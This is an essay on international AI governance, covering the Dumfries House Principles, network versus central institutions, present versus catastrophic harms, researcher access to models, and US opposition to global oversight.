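A ban on releasing models that give substantial help with biological weapons would have the same problem, because it would depend on the developer's tests. If the tests missed the danger, outsiders might learn of it only after an arrest or an attack.

Companies have been willing to sign more general promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles in December 2026. The talks had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting in Scotland. A charitable foundation drafted the text.

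### Would a network do better?

Brookings argued in 2024 against building new central institutions. It said that a network of overlapping bodies is quicker than a central one and harder to capture, and that small groups of like-minded countries can avoid gridlock and then bring others in. Its best example is the OECD's AI principles of 2019. They grew out of G7 meetings in 2016 and 2017, became the basis for the G20's principles, and now have the support of more than 50 countries.

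Cihon and colleagues partly agree, because a whole network fails only if every body in it fails at once, whereas a single institution can fail alone. But they point out that powerful states and companies can afford to send people to every meeting, which makes it easier for them to capture a network. Strong states can also move a subject to whichever body suits them, as rich countries did when they steered intellectual property away from the UN's trade and development conference and eventually into the WTO. Separate bodies sometimes organise themselves into something more coherent, as trade agreements did before the WTO, but that took decades.

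The principles are also an easier test of a network than loss of control and catastrophic misuse are. A network can spread a text quickly once somebody has written it, but that doesn't help if every member leaves the same subject to the others. The objection also applies mainly to a central body. Creating a named group within the UN panel or the OECD would leave the network in place and is compatible with Brookings' advice to adapt existing bodies.

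### Present harms

Another worry is that a mandate for severe risks would take money and attention from dealing with the harm AI already does. Critics of the Bletchley summit and of the EU's code have said this, and Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made the point in its title. Balaraman Ravindran still holds a similar view.

The EU's experience gives the objection some support. The code dropped discrimination from its named risks, and the rules on hiring software were delayed while those on advanced models were not. The critics would expect this pattern, though it doesn't prove that one caused the other.

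One proposal is to keep the mandate narrow. Ho and colleagues want a governance organisation to focus on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, which would leave jobs and bias to the bodies that already deal with them. The separate working groups in the Oxford plan serve the same purpose. Neither design does much to protect budgets or ministers' attention.

The line between severe and present harm is also becoming less clear. In November 2026, a cyber attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six combined. People who depend on benefits have an interest in someone being responsible for that risk. Yet in October, Breese (2026) had reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the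 British government was struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address.

### Owners without powers or access

A body can have a clear mandate and still achieve little. Cihon and colleagues cite the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which discusses subjects that cut across many organisations but has no mandate even to consolidate principles, let alone negotiate agreements. The EU's AI Office can do more because it has legal powers.

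Ho and colleagues expect developers to resist giving outside researchers access to their models, because outsiders might copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it. They suggest giving different researchers different levels of access. People who design tests or attack a model to find its weaknesses can often work with the same kind of access that customers have. Those who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but may not need those of the latest and most sensitive model.

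An owner with access to models but few powers can still have an effect, as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models, has just shown. It wrote to Prime Minister Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. He had the letter published, announced a cabinet committee on AI, and promised to put the subject at the top of the G20's agenda. An international group would find it harder to get access to models or a leader ready to act on its warnings. Companies could also turn down its requests, just as they can decline the independent testing that Britain now offers them.

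### If the major powers refuse

The United States opposes giving any global body authority over AI. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that his adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that week that there were no grounds for pausing AI development or restricting it through new global structures. Kratsios wanted countries to build their own ability to understand and use the technology.

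Few other leaders take this position. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the countries that lead in AI to share information on emerging risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. President Lula of Brazil wants regulation. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China doesn't oppose international oversight within the UN, and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) finds that Trump's view contrasts even with Xi Jinping's. OpenAI also partly disagrees with its own government. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes a mechanism to link national and international standards, along with common ways to report incidents, but the company wants the United States to lead.

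The American position still matters despite its isolation, because many of the leading developers are American. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of both the United States and China. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues raised the possibility that the real problem was geopolitical, in which case a new institution would only add another layer to the dispute.

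They suggest ways around a refusal, as do Ho and colleagues. Governments can divide an agreement into parts, so that a powerful state can join one without accepting the rest. A smaller group of countries can start without the others, though Ho and colleagues warn that latecomers may then be harder to recruit. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries that don't meet the standard, much as states turn away aircraft from countries that don't meet international aviation standards. An import ban would be a serious threat to a small exporter, but it is hard to imagine most governments cutting off American AI.

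Incident reporting is probably the easiest part to separate from the rest. It would not require the US government to accept a global regulator. It is also one of Burnham's guardrails, and OpenAI supports a version of it. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
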